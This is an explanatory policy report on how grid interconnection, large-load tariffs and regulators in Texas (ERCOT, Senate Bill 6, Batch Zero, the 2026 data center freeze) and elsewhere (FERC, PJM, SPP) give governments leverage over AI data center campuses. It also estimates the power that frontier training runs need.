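# Grid connection and large-load rules as leverage over AI data centers

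## How does a data center get its electricity, and who has a say over it?

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the storage, network equipment and cooling they need to run. Most American data centers buy their electricity from the local utility, over the same wires as the homes and shops around them. The utility has to connect them, a regional grid operator may have to study how they will affect the grid, and state and federal regulators approve the rules and prices. For decades this was routine because demand grew slowly. AI has changed that, and companies now request as much power for the newest campuses as a city uses. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, put data centers at about 4.7 percent of American electricity use in 2024. They cite a Department of Energy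 study that projects 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030.

### Megawatts, campuses and training runs

Watts measure the rate of energy use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. According to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, 20 MW will run roughly 16,500 homes or a large university campus. At that ratio, 500 MW will run about 400,000 homes. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

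The largest AI campuses can now draw more power than San Diego. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW as of November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. These figures are capacities for the computing hardware alone, and a site may draw less at any given moment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent at peak on Epoch's default assumptions, so New Carlisle would need about 1.25 GW from its supply at full load. Epoch estimates the capacities from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. About 80 percent of the time, such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is too loose to be sure whether New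 Carlisle or Colossus 2 is larger.

Two kinds of work fill these buildings. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model: thousands of chips work through vast amounts of data together, and for the leading models a single training run now lasts more than a hundred days. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. One campus can do both, or run many jobs at once, so the size of a site is only a ceiling on the size of any run inside it. (A large run also has a recognizable power rhythm.)

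The best public account of how much power a run takes is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. Two years later xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. Behind the rise is a simple relation:

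growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The compute used for frontier training runs grows fourfold each year, while the runs get 26 percent longer and the hardware gets 40 percent more energy-efficient. At those rates, the power a run needs grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. From 2018 to 2025, the observed factor was 2.2. EPRI projects that a single frontier run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI projects 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030.

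That forecast dates from August 2025, and data center construction has kept up with it so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, which implies that power grows roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times a year after allowing for more efficient chips. If the power needed for the largest training run grew 2.2 times a year from Grok 3 onward, it would reach about 330 MW in 2026 and 725 MW in 2027. A 500 MW campus is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one frontier training run if the developer keeps the run on one site, though companies have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

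Proposals about AI often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, but the Memphis figures work out to about 1,500 watts per chip, including servers, cooling and the rest of the building. Ten thousand H100s therefore need about 7 MW for the chips alone, or about 15 MW for the whole facility. Nvidia's next-generation B200 does about 62 percent more computing per watt than the H100, so a metered megawatt represents more AI computing each year.

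### From first request to switch-on

Suppose a developer wants to connect a 500 MW data center campus to the grid in one of the 13 states covered by PJM, the country's largest grid operator. A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage transmission system, but utilities usually own the wires. The sequence of studies, agreements and construction work needed to connect the campus is called interconnection. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) divides it into seven stages, based on the few utilities and regions that have a complete process.

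The developer first tells the local utility what it plans to build, and the utility explains its requirements and gives a realistic date for connection. The developer then submits a formal application with a deposit, the site, the size of the load, technical models of the equipment and a schedule for how demand will grow. This puts the project in the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study and connection. At 500 MW, it will need a direct link to the transmission system. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, from the clean-energy nonprofit RMI, puts the usual threshold for that at about 20 MW.

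Three studies come next, each more detailed than the last. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and timetable. A system impact study then simulates the grid with the new campus connected, typically at the summer and winter peaks and in a mild spring hour, to check for overloaded lines or unstable voltages. RMI considers this the critical step because it determines which upgrades are needed and who is responsible for them. The utility normally runs this study, but in a region like PJM's the grid operator may review the result or run its own check for harm to the wider system. Finally, a facilities study turns the list of upgrades into engineering designs.

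If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement and often posts substantial collateral. The utility builds the upgrades and the developer builds the campus. After testing, the utility switches on the power. The whole process takes several months to several years, according to RMI. A data center takes two or three years to build and new transmission usually takes much longer, so the grid often delays projects.

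The developer deals mainly with the utility throughout. State law gives the utility a monopoly in its territory, and in exchange it must serve everyone there at rates that a state commission approves. The utility therefore has little freedom to refuse a paying customer permanently. It can make the customer wait until the grid is strong enough, and if the backlog is large enough, the wait has much the same effect as a refusal. The commission decides what the data center pays for power and on what retail terms. State and local authorities also decide whether the developer may build there.

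The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. It approves PJM's rules and the method for dividing the cost of wider grid upgrades among utilities. Until 2026 FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over connecting retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for loads above 20 MW. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering PJM and five other grid operators to defend or change their large-load rules. The PJM order, which Construction Dive quotes, leaves states in charge of the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project. The federal role is growing, but its limits remain unclear, and two bills before Congress would state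 explicitly that FERC has authority over connecting large loads.

This arrangement has gaps. Connection studies test whether the wires can carry a new load, but RMI points out that they do not establish whether the region has enough power plants to serve it. That is left to wholesale markets or the utility's long-term plans. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for power plants and grid companies, but as of June 2026 it had none for large loads. Thomas and Matevosyan note that a 1 GW data center could escape obligations that apply to a 20 MW wind farm. NERC expects to send FERC its first proposed requirements for large loads by the end of 2026.

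The parties involved also vary by place. Much of the West and Southeast has no regional grid operator, and one utility plans the power plants, the transmission and the local wires, so the developer deals with a single company. At a rural cooperative, a board elected by the members may make the decision, particularly when the new customer would use more power than all the existing ones combined.

### Why most of Texas lies outside FERC's ordinary authority

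FERC's authority over electricity rests on interstate commerce. When Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, Texas utilities avoided federal regulation by not sending power across state lines, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texplainer* (2011). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), formed in 1970, runs a grid that still lies entirely within the state, is not synchronized with neighboring grids and carries about 90 percent of Texas's load. FERC states that transmission wholly within ERCOT falls outside sections 203, 205 and 206 of the Act. FERC issued its June 2026 orders under section 206, so they went to six other grid operators but not to ERCOT.

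The exemption from FERC oversight has limits. The Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future* explains that some Texas utilities are outside ERCOT and trade in markets that FERC oversees. FERC's list of the sections under which it lacks jurisdiction over ERCOT also leaves out section 215, the basis for NERC's reliability standards.

Within ERCOT, however, Texas makes decisions that elsewhere fall partly to the federal government. The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees both the wholesale and retail markets. It approved ERCOT's new connection rules for large loads in May 2025, and they took effect that December, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The legislature also passed a large-load law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. In August 2026 the governor ordered a pause on data center development until an audit of the projects in ERCOT's connection process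 was complete. He sent the order to the utility commission and ERCOT, which are in charge of connections. New York had imposed a statewide pause three weeks earlier, as Lawson and colleagues report, but it did so by withholding state environmental permits.

### Four ways to supply a campus

How much any of these bodies can do depends on where the campus gets its electricity. Most commonly, it all comes from the grid. Many companies also sign a power purchase agreement, a contract with a particular wind farm or reactor, but the plant still feeds the grid and the campus still draws from it, so the utility has the same leverage. Backup diesel generators don't change that much either, since their owners expect to run them for only a few hours a year.

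A campus can also keep its grid connection and generate its own power behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The power usually comes from gas turbines, which may cover part of the load permanently, or all of it until the utility can supply it. xAI's Memphis site ran partly on gas generators in 2025 while it waited for more grid power.

Co-location means building a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly, but this arrangement can still need a regulator's consent. The best-known case is at the 2,520 MW Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Because the station is also connected to PJM's grid, the deal to supply the data center needed an amended federal connection agreement, which FERC rejected in November 2024, as Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* describes.

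Only an off-grid campus has no electrical connection to the public system. It still needs land, fuel and environmental permits, but it doesn't depend on a utility for power, so grid rules lose most of their leverage over it.

These categories overlap, and developers have announced far more capacity than they have built. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis by the data firm Cleanview, which found that a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use behind-the-meter generation. Only about 2 GW of that generation, or 2.2 percent, was running by the middle of 2026. Data centers still get most of their power from the grid, and Lawson and colleagues expect developers to keep preferring it.

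### Four powers over a connected campus

Leverage over a data center means a power that can change what the data center does. A grid connection gives rise to four:

- The power to delay or refuse. A utility can hold a project back until it has built the upgrades, and a state can stop the process altogether for a time.
- The power to set terms. Connection agreements, tariffs and grid operators' rules determine what a campus pays, how its equipment must behave and whether it must cut its demand when the grid is short.
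- The power to see. The utility knows the location, the requested load and the planned growth before construction starts, and afterwards it has the meter. Outsiders see far less, and comprehensive public statistics on data centers' consumption do not exist.
- The power to cut off. In an emergency a grid operator can have a customer's supply curtailed, meaning reduced on instruction, or ended.

Different bodies hold these powers, and a body that holds one doesn't necessarily hold the others. A state commission may approve the terms of a data center's electric service without seeing its meter readings, and a grid operator that can order a cut in its power use may have had no part in the service contract.

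Legislators and regulators created all four for reasons of reliability and cost. FERC describes its 2026 orders as a way to connect large users faster while consumers keep "reliable, affordable power". The Texas governor said his pause was needed to keep the grid stable. AI appears in these documents as a source of demand. Thomas and Matevosyan's list of what an application covers includes the size of the load, the site, the equipment and the growth schedule, but not what the servers will compute.

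## How much control does the connection queue give over a project?

Texas has made heavy use of its power to delay grid connections. In the fourteen months from June 2025, the state passed a law on who may join the connection queue, replaced the method for processing the queue, and then paused it for data centers while officials questioned the developers.

### A queue five times the record peak

In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking 438 GW of requests from large loads, nearly 90 percent of it from data centers (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). By early August, the total was 474 GW (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The queue grew by 36 GW in about seven weeks, equal to two-fifths of ERCOT's record peak demand of a little over 90 GW.

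Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In April, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the forecast was higher than the growth he expected. Both remarks come from Kern (2026), *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

The numbers are inflated because grid connections are scarce and applying is cheap, so developers have reason to apply early and in several places. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and has found three possible sites, each in a different utility's territory. It can apply for all three and build wherever power is available first. The utilities' queues then hold 1,500 MW of requests for 500 MW of data center. A $100,000 study fee for a 500 MW request is $200 per megawatt, too little to deter extra applications.

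Requests like these slow down the real projects. ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time, and each study had to make assumptions about the other projects. When a neighboring project dropped out or changed size, engineers might have to redo the study. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes a growing backlog of unresolved requests and repeated restudies. A utility may also build a transmission line for a campus that never opens, leaving other customers at risk of paying what the industry calls stranded costs.

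### Senate Bill 6

The legislature had already tried to deal with this in Senate Bill 6. The House passed it 103 to 25 on May 27, 2025, and the Senate accepted the House's amendments 31 to 0 two days later. Blumrosen (2026), in *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*, dates the bill's enactment to June 2025. Because both majorities were above two-thirds, the bill's last clause made it take effect as soon as it became law rather than on September 1, the fallback date.

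The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* instructs the state utility commission to write connection standards for the ERCOT region. It lists what the standards must contain but leaves most of the detail to the commission. The standards apply to a new or expanded connection that would take the total load at one site above 75 MW, a threshold the commission may lower but not raise. The customer must pay a flat study fee of at least $100,000 and show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or some other legal interest. It must also make a financial commitment toward the transmission it needs, for example by posting security for each megawatt or paying for equipment in advance.

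The act tackles duplicates directly. A customer must tell the utility if it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. A rival request in another state falls outside that duty. (The act's other disclosure duties and its emergency powers mostly matter once a campus is running.)

The act sets up a separate review for most deals that attach a new campus to an existing power plant, which a developer might try in the hope of avoiding the queue. Once ERCOT has the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, deny it or impose conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal counts as approved. The act sets no comparable time limit on the ordinary queue.

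The stated aims are to support business development, avoid stranded costs and keep the grid reliable, and none of the listed standards concerns computing.

### What a place in the queue costs

The commission published its draft of the standards, rule 25.194, on March 12, 2026. It was much tougher than the statutory minimum. Before ERCOT would study a project, the developer had to sign a preliminary contract with the utility. Blumrosen lists what that required: a deed, a lease lasting at least five years from the target switch-on date, or a signed option on the land; plans for permits and site studies; a study fee of $100,000 to $300,000, depending on size; and security of $50,000 per megawatt of peak demand. For a 500 MW campus the security comes to:

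500 MW × $50,000 per MW = $25 million

If the developer withdrew, the utility would deduct its costs and keep about 80 percent of the balance. With no costs to deduct, the developer would lose $20 million of its $25 million. If it went ahead, it would have 30 days after the study to sign a final agreement and pay a non-refundable fee, also $50,000 per megawatt. The security counted toward that fee, so the whole $25 million would then become non-refundable, even if the campus never drew any power. The developer would also have to pay in full for its own connecting lines and substation upgrades.

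*Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) reports that large customers disliked the fee, the forfeiture and the penalties for building up their load late. Utilities objected because the draft made them subtract the fees and forfeited security from the investment on which they earn a return, so every failed project would have reduced their earnings.

The commission softened much of this in the final rule it adopted on September 18, 2026. It dropped the non-refundable fee and set later deadlines for switching on, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The study fee is a flat $100,000, and a customer can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The utility then deducts any unpaid bills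 from the customer's security and returns the rest.

A developer that ran two years late with a $25 million deposit and no bills outstanding would therefore get the full deposit back, whereas under the draft it would have lost all of it. If a developer withdraws by choice, Senate Bill 6 requires a refund "in whole or in part" after any debts are deducted, so the commission has some room to let utilities keep a share.

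Deposits deter developers who have little money and no tenant. Posting $50,000 per megawatt on the full 474 GW would take $23.7 billion, and many of the companies behind those requests surely couldn't pay their share, but the builders of the largest AI campuses could. SpaceX plans to spend $24 billion on a data center at Starbase, and a $25 million deposit would be about a thousandth of that. If the deposit is refundable, the only cost is tying up the money. The state's hold over a well-funded developer comes from its control of the timetable.

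### Batch Zero

On June 18, 2026, the commission approved a new way of studying large loads. ERCOT would put every qualifying project of 75 MW or more into a single study of the whole grid and share out the available capacity among them. The first group is called Batch Zero. The commission also cut the non-refundable fees that developers would have to pay, according to Webb (2026) in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*. BIC Magazine's *Texas regulators pass plan to manage massive power use by data centers* quotes Gleeson as saying the changes "ensure we know who is serious about connecting to the Texas grid".

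As approved, before the freeze upset the dates, the process had five steps:

1. By July 10, 2026, the most advanced projects had to meet the criteria for "Base Load". ERCOT includes these in its model but doesn't test them further or ration their power.
2. By July 24, other projects had to show site control, post security and submit a notarized statement of their eligibility. ERCOT calls these "Studied Loads".
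3. By August 7, ERCOT would announce how it had classified each project. A project in neither group could not switch on until a later batch had studied it.
4. By April 9, 2027, ERCOT would simulate the grid with the whole batch connected and allocate megawatts to each Studied Load for years one to six.
5. By June 1, 2027, a second study would identify the new transmission the batch needed and what it would cost. A final transmission plan would follow in the fall.

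Step four gives each Studied Load one figure for the power it can draw at any time and another for the full peak it requested. Suppose our 500 MW campus gets 300 MW of firm supply. It can accept 300 MW as its limit, pair with generation on its own site to cover the other 200 MW, or agree to follow ERCOT's dispatch instructions at all times, which lets it draw up to 500 MW when the grid has room but requires it to cut back when told. ERCOT can therefore connect a campus early without guaranteeing its full requested peak.

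The developer had to choose among these options by July 10, 2026, about nine months before it would learn its firm allocation. A cautious developer would accept the duty to cut back, which gives ERCOT more flexible customers than it would get if developers knew their allocations first.

ERCOT was strict about entry to Batch Zero. On July 24 it received 41 requests for exceptions to the eligibility rules, 21 of them from projects without a qualifying study. It declined to pass those 21 on to the commission, which excluded the projects unless they could qualify by another route. Walton reports that the next batch was expected to open in summer 2027. A project that missed Batch Zero would wait about a year longer for its study to begin, and longer still for power. That delay would be serious for a frontier AI developer. If the power needed for the largest training runs keeps growing 2.2 times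 a year, a campus just big enough for one today will be less than half the necessary size in a year.

### The freeze

On August 3, 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the batch, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any of them proceed. In June he had asked only for a review of data centers' effect on the grid and on household bills. Under the August letter, projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could be denied access to the grid, as Patel reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

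ERCOT stopped classifying and studying Batch Zero projects. It also announced that it would not let any data center or cryptocurrency mine of 75 MW or more switch on until it had verified the project. Many developers had posted their $50,000 per megawatt less than two weeks earlier.

Senate Bill 6 contains no provision for a general pause, and ERCOT's own rules obliged it to keep to the Batch Zero timetable. On August 10, ERCOT asked the commission to excuse it from three of those rules, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. It wanted relief from the August 7 deadline, more time to tell developers about faults in their technical models (with the usual 24 days to fix them), and permission to include projects that looked likely to count as Base Load in the grid-stability assessments required before switch-on. Six projects due to start in the first quarter of 2027 needed the August assessment,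 and up to 17 due in the second quarter needed the November one. Passing an assessment would not permit a project to switch on, but a project that missed its assessment would automatically have lost its start date. The request offered no equivalent help to projects due to start before January 2027 that had already completed their assessments. The commission did not act on August 14 and was expected to take up the matter on August 20.

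ERCOT split the work into two audits:

| | Batch Zero audit | Community impact audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Any load of 75 MW or more seeking a place in Batch Zero, including factories | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet switched on, in Batch Zero or not |
| What ERCOT asks | Evidence for the sworn claims that made the project eligible | Ownership, public subsidies, grid and on-site power, electricity and water use, cooling, steps to limit local harm |
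| Penalty for silence | Removal from Batch Zero | A mention in ERCOT's report to the commission |

A 500 MW data center in Batch Zero faced both, while a 500 MW steel mill faced only the first and a 40 MW data center only the second. If the Batch Zero audit showed that a project's sworn statement was materially false, ERCOT would also remove the project after giving the developer a chance to explain.

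Governor Abbott had warned that projects could lose access to the grid for withholding ownership or water information, but ERCOT's August filing did not make answering the community questions a condition of eligibility for Batch Zero. ERCOT already had authority under its rules to check the eligibility claims and had planned to do so while the study ran. The freeze moved those checks ahead of the study, so no project could proceed until they were done.

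### What the developers did

Within a week, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to Governor Abbott's standards for data centers, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

The community survey went to more than 400 data center projects in September, as Weber reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). It had more than 250 questions. By November 5, 93 percent of 465 projects had answered, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and by December 3, 95 percent had, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Texas had previously struggled to get data centers to report their water use. In September, Abbott was still ordering the state's water agency to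 take enforcement action over missing reports.

ERCOT had promised developers that it would keep their individual answers confidential. It then asked them to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates, but by December 3 developers had agreed for only six projects. ERCOT thought that developers were worried about revealing exact locations, and offered to publish the county instead. Some also had "secondary concerns", but ERCOT refused to let them pick which answers to release. It won't name the projects whose developers decline.

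The gap between 95 percent and six projects is good evidence, though not proof, that the queue led companies to answer. Answering in confidence is easier than agreeing to publication, so some of the gap would have existed without a freeze. Still, these companies told the state things they were unwilling to tell the public, and they did so while ERCOT was holding up their connections.

It is harder to judge how reliable the answers are. ERCOT can check a lease or a deposit against documents. The community survey covers campuses that aren't running yet, so answers about water or electricity use are partly forecasts. Ownership and subsidies should be easier to verify.

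Published complaints are mostly about timing and money. Lawyers for the industry warned that the missed classifications left developers, investors and lenders unsure of their schedules. A note on Mondaq (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting up outside ERCOT's process, an option that limits how much pressure the state can apply.

The freeze also caused problems for the grid operator, ERCOT, which needs credible estimates of future demand to plan the system. Officials said the pause could affect its next long-term load forecast and reliability assessment, as Walton reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

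### How far the freeze reached

A queue controls only the projects still waiting in it. The community audit left out data centers that had already switched on, and construction continued at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, in the middle of the freeze, although Oracle hasn't confirmed that date, according to Kern.

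Abbott tried to widen the pause on September 21 by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data center projects until ERCOT had finished. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that he set no end date. But in October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that some construction permits were still going through. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit on paper.

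On November 3 Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on data centers. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before ERCOT had published any findings. The first permit after that appears to have been an air permit for SpaceX's Starbase project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign.

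That restart applied to environmental permits. ERCOT had required its own verification before projects could switch on, and as of December 3 it planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present the findings to the utility commission on December 17. Even if ERCOT meets that schedule, the freeze will have held up connections for more than four months.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to keep data center approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. The wait would then depend on the legislature, whereas under Abbott's order a developer could help its own case by answering quickly and accurately.

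## What terms do grid operators outside Texas attach to a connection?

Grid operators outside Texas are rewriting their connection rules under federal pressure. Under many of the new rules, a data center can get power earlier if it lets the grid operator interrupt its supply. FERC has approved some of these arrangements, but in October 2026 it rejected a major proposal from PJM, largely because the proposal would have taken over decisions that belong to the states.

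### Six orders instead of one rule

FERC opened docket RM26-4 in response to Energy Secretary Chris Wright's October 23, 2025 directive on loads above 20 MW. FERC asked whether a data center that agrees to curtail its power use should move through its studies faster, perhaps in 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

On June 18, 2026, FERC sent separate "show cause" orders to PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and the grid operators for New York, New England, California and much of the Midwest, rather than issuing the draft national rule many observers expected. A show cause order puts the burden on the operator to justify its existing rules. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, note that the six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's load. FERC took no action outside them,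 according to Bracewell (2026), so utilities in much of the Southeast and West received no order.

Wilson and Li think FERC chose this route partly because orders to operators it already regulates are easier to defend against challenges from states. Separate orders also allow for regional differences. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive think FERC wanted to save time by skipping the public comment period that a new rule requires. According to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, they doubt it will work, partly because the grid operators have their own interests in how large loads connect.

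The orders suggest a threshold of 50 MW, for sites connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) groups FERC's concerns into five matters:

1. A clear process for applications and studies. FERC suggests finishing a study within 60 to 90 days.
2. Protection for other customers, who could otherwise pay for upgrades built for a data center.
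3. Rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant or generate their own power. (PJM's version was already the subject of a separate case.)
4. Service options for customers that can reduce their use on request.
5. Joint studies of new power plants and the large loads they would serve nearby.

Replies were due on August 17, 2026, but FERC let operators ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own proposals. Most proposals arrived in mid-November, around the end of that extension. Comment periods were still open on December 1, and PJM has asked for a decision by mid-March 2027. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

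### A data center beside a power plant

FERC had already worked out detailed terms for co-located data centers in PJM. Three months after rejecting the Susquehanna deal, it ordered PJM to defend its lack of clear rules for co-location. On December 18, 2025, it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable.

A utility usually buys transmission service from PJM on a data center's behalf. FERC told PJM to offer three new services for co-located data centers in addition to the existing network service. A grid operator plans to provide firm service even when the grid is under strain, but may interrupt non-firm service under stated conditions.

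Suppose a 300 MW data center normally takes 200 MW from the power plant next door and 100 MW from the grid. The options work roughly as follows:

| Service | What the customer gains | What PJM may interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Firm service for the full 300 MW, even if the plant fails, once the necessary upgrades are built | Nothing in normal conditions |
| Interim network service | Grid power before those upgrades are finished | All of the grid supply, until the upgrades are in service |
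| Firm contract demand | A firm reservation of 100 MW, so PJM plans and buys generation capacity for only that much | Any draw above 100 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power when the lines have room, with no charge for generation capacity | All of the grid supply in an emergency or when the lines are full |

The differences matter most when something fails. If the power plant shuts down, a data center with firm contract demand must drop from 300 MW to 100 MW. If the plant is running but the grid is in an emergency, a data center with non-firm service loses its 100 MW of grid power and keeps running on the plant's 200 MW. If the plant shuts down during a grid emergency, the data center with non-firm service has only its backup supply.

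Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes how the firm reservation works. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* reports that both contract-demand services require a meter separate from the power plant's and equipment that limits the data center's draw under certain conditions. With a separate meter, the plant's output can't mask how much the data center uses.

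In June 2026 FERC largely upheld this decision and set some of the rates and terms for the new services. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which FERC issued the same day, asked PJM to consider similar services for flexible data centers that have no power plant beside them.

PJM's November filing adds penalties. Holland & Knight report that customers taking the new services would have to show they can cut their power use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed to follow a curtailment instruction would be suspended for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. If a data center had no other supply, the suspension could cut off its power for as long as a frontier training run takes. PJM wants the services to start on March 16, 2027.

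FERC told PJM to minimize disruption to existing commercial arrangements, so campuses already running would largely keep their current terms. PJM proposes to record how much service each existing large load has and to study any increase. An existing campus would therefore go through the new process when it expanded.

### The Southwest Power Pool's large-load process

SPP, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, was further ahead. FERC accepted its process for "high impact large loads" in January 2026 and later used SPP's 50 MW threshold in the six show cause orders. The process also covers sites as small as 10 MW if they connect at 69 kilovolts or less.

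A new load may need up to three studies beyond the usual ones. The main study requires a $10,000 non-refundable fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if SPP needs a detailed simulation of how the site's electronics interact with the grid. These sums are small for the builder of an AI campus. The operating conditions are more demanding. The company that registers the load must:

- send data on its power use to the operator in real time;
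- give the transmission operator a way to disconnect the load remotely;
- change its draw by no more than 20 MW per minute unless told otherwise;
- avoid drawing power for which it has no transmission service.

At 20 MW per minute, a 300 MW campus would take 15 minutes to go from zero to full power. The remote disconnection requirement gives the operator a physical means to cut the supply without waiting for the data center's staff to act. (When an operator may use such a power is a separate legal question.)

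In June 2026 FERC also accepted SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, or CHILLS. It gives a data center whatever grid power is available while the customer secures enough generation or waits for upgrades, and SPP may curtail or interrupt that supply. The service lasts at most seven years, a limit meant to push customers toward firm service.

SPP proposed another interruptible service in November, for places that need no grid upgrades. Customers could use it for one to ten years, but SPP would cut their draw to zero whenever the local wholesale price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. Holland & Knight notes that this threshold is well below the price triggers proposed in New York, New England and the Midwest. A campus on this service might therefore lose power much more often than one that faces cuts only in emergencies.

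SPP also wants to limit how much other customers pay toward each new connection to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. For a 300 MW campus, the $25 million limit would apply, because $500,000 per megawatt comes to $150 million. If the campus needed $60 million of upgrades, it would have to pay the remaining $35 million over up to 40 years.

### PJM's plan to connect data centers before there is enough generation

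PJM is short of power plants as well as wires. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. In July 2026, its auction for generation capacity in 2028/2029 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for reliability, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*.

PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could deny service to large loads it couldn't supply reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). PJM therefore needed a way to connect new data centers without making shortages worse for everyone else.

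In July its board announced a package that included a special purchase of new generation capacity, a registry of large loads and new curtailment rules. A data center could connect without bringing new generation if it agreed to be cut off before other customers in a shortage. FERC accepted the capacity purchase on September 29 but suspended it until February 28, 2027, while examining who should pay.

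On October 9 FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan, so PJM did not gain the power to cut off new data centers first. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Fox 32 Chicago) explains that PJM had gone too far in telling states and utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates. FERC did approve the registry, which gives PJM more information about its largest customers by requiring utilities to report those that use large amounts of power at one site.

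FERC had approved SPP's interruptible service four months earlier. The most likely reason for the different result is that SPP's customers ask for interruptible service, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed a lower priority on new data centers that did not bring generation. The difference can be small in practice, since a developer facing years of delay may have little choice. New England's November proposal would require new large loads that want firm service to bring new power supply, so it will test how far the October ruling reaches.

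### Earlier power in exchange for interruptions

Under PJM's interim service and CHILLS, developers get power before the grid can guarantee it, and in return the operator can cut their power when supplies are tight. ERCOT makes the same basic exchange when it offers extra power to campuses that follow its dispatch instructions.

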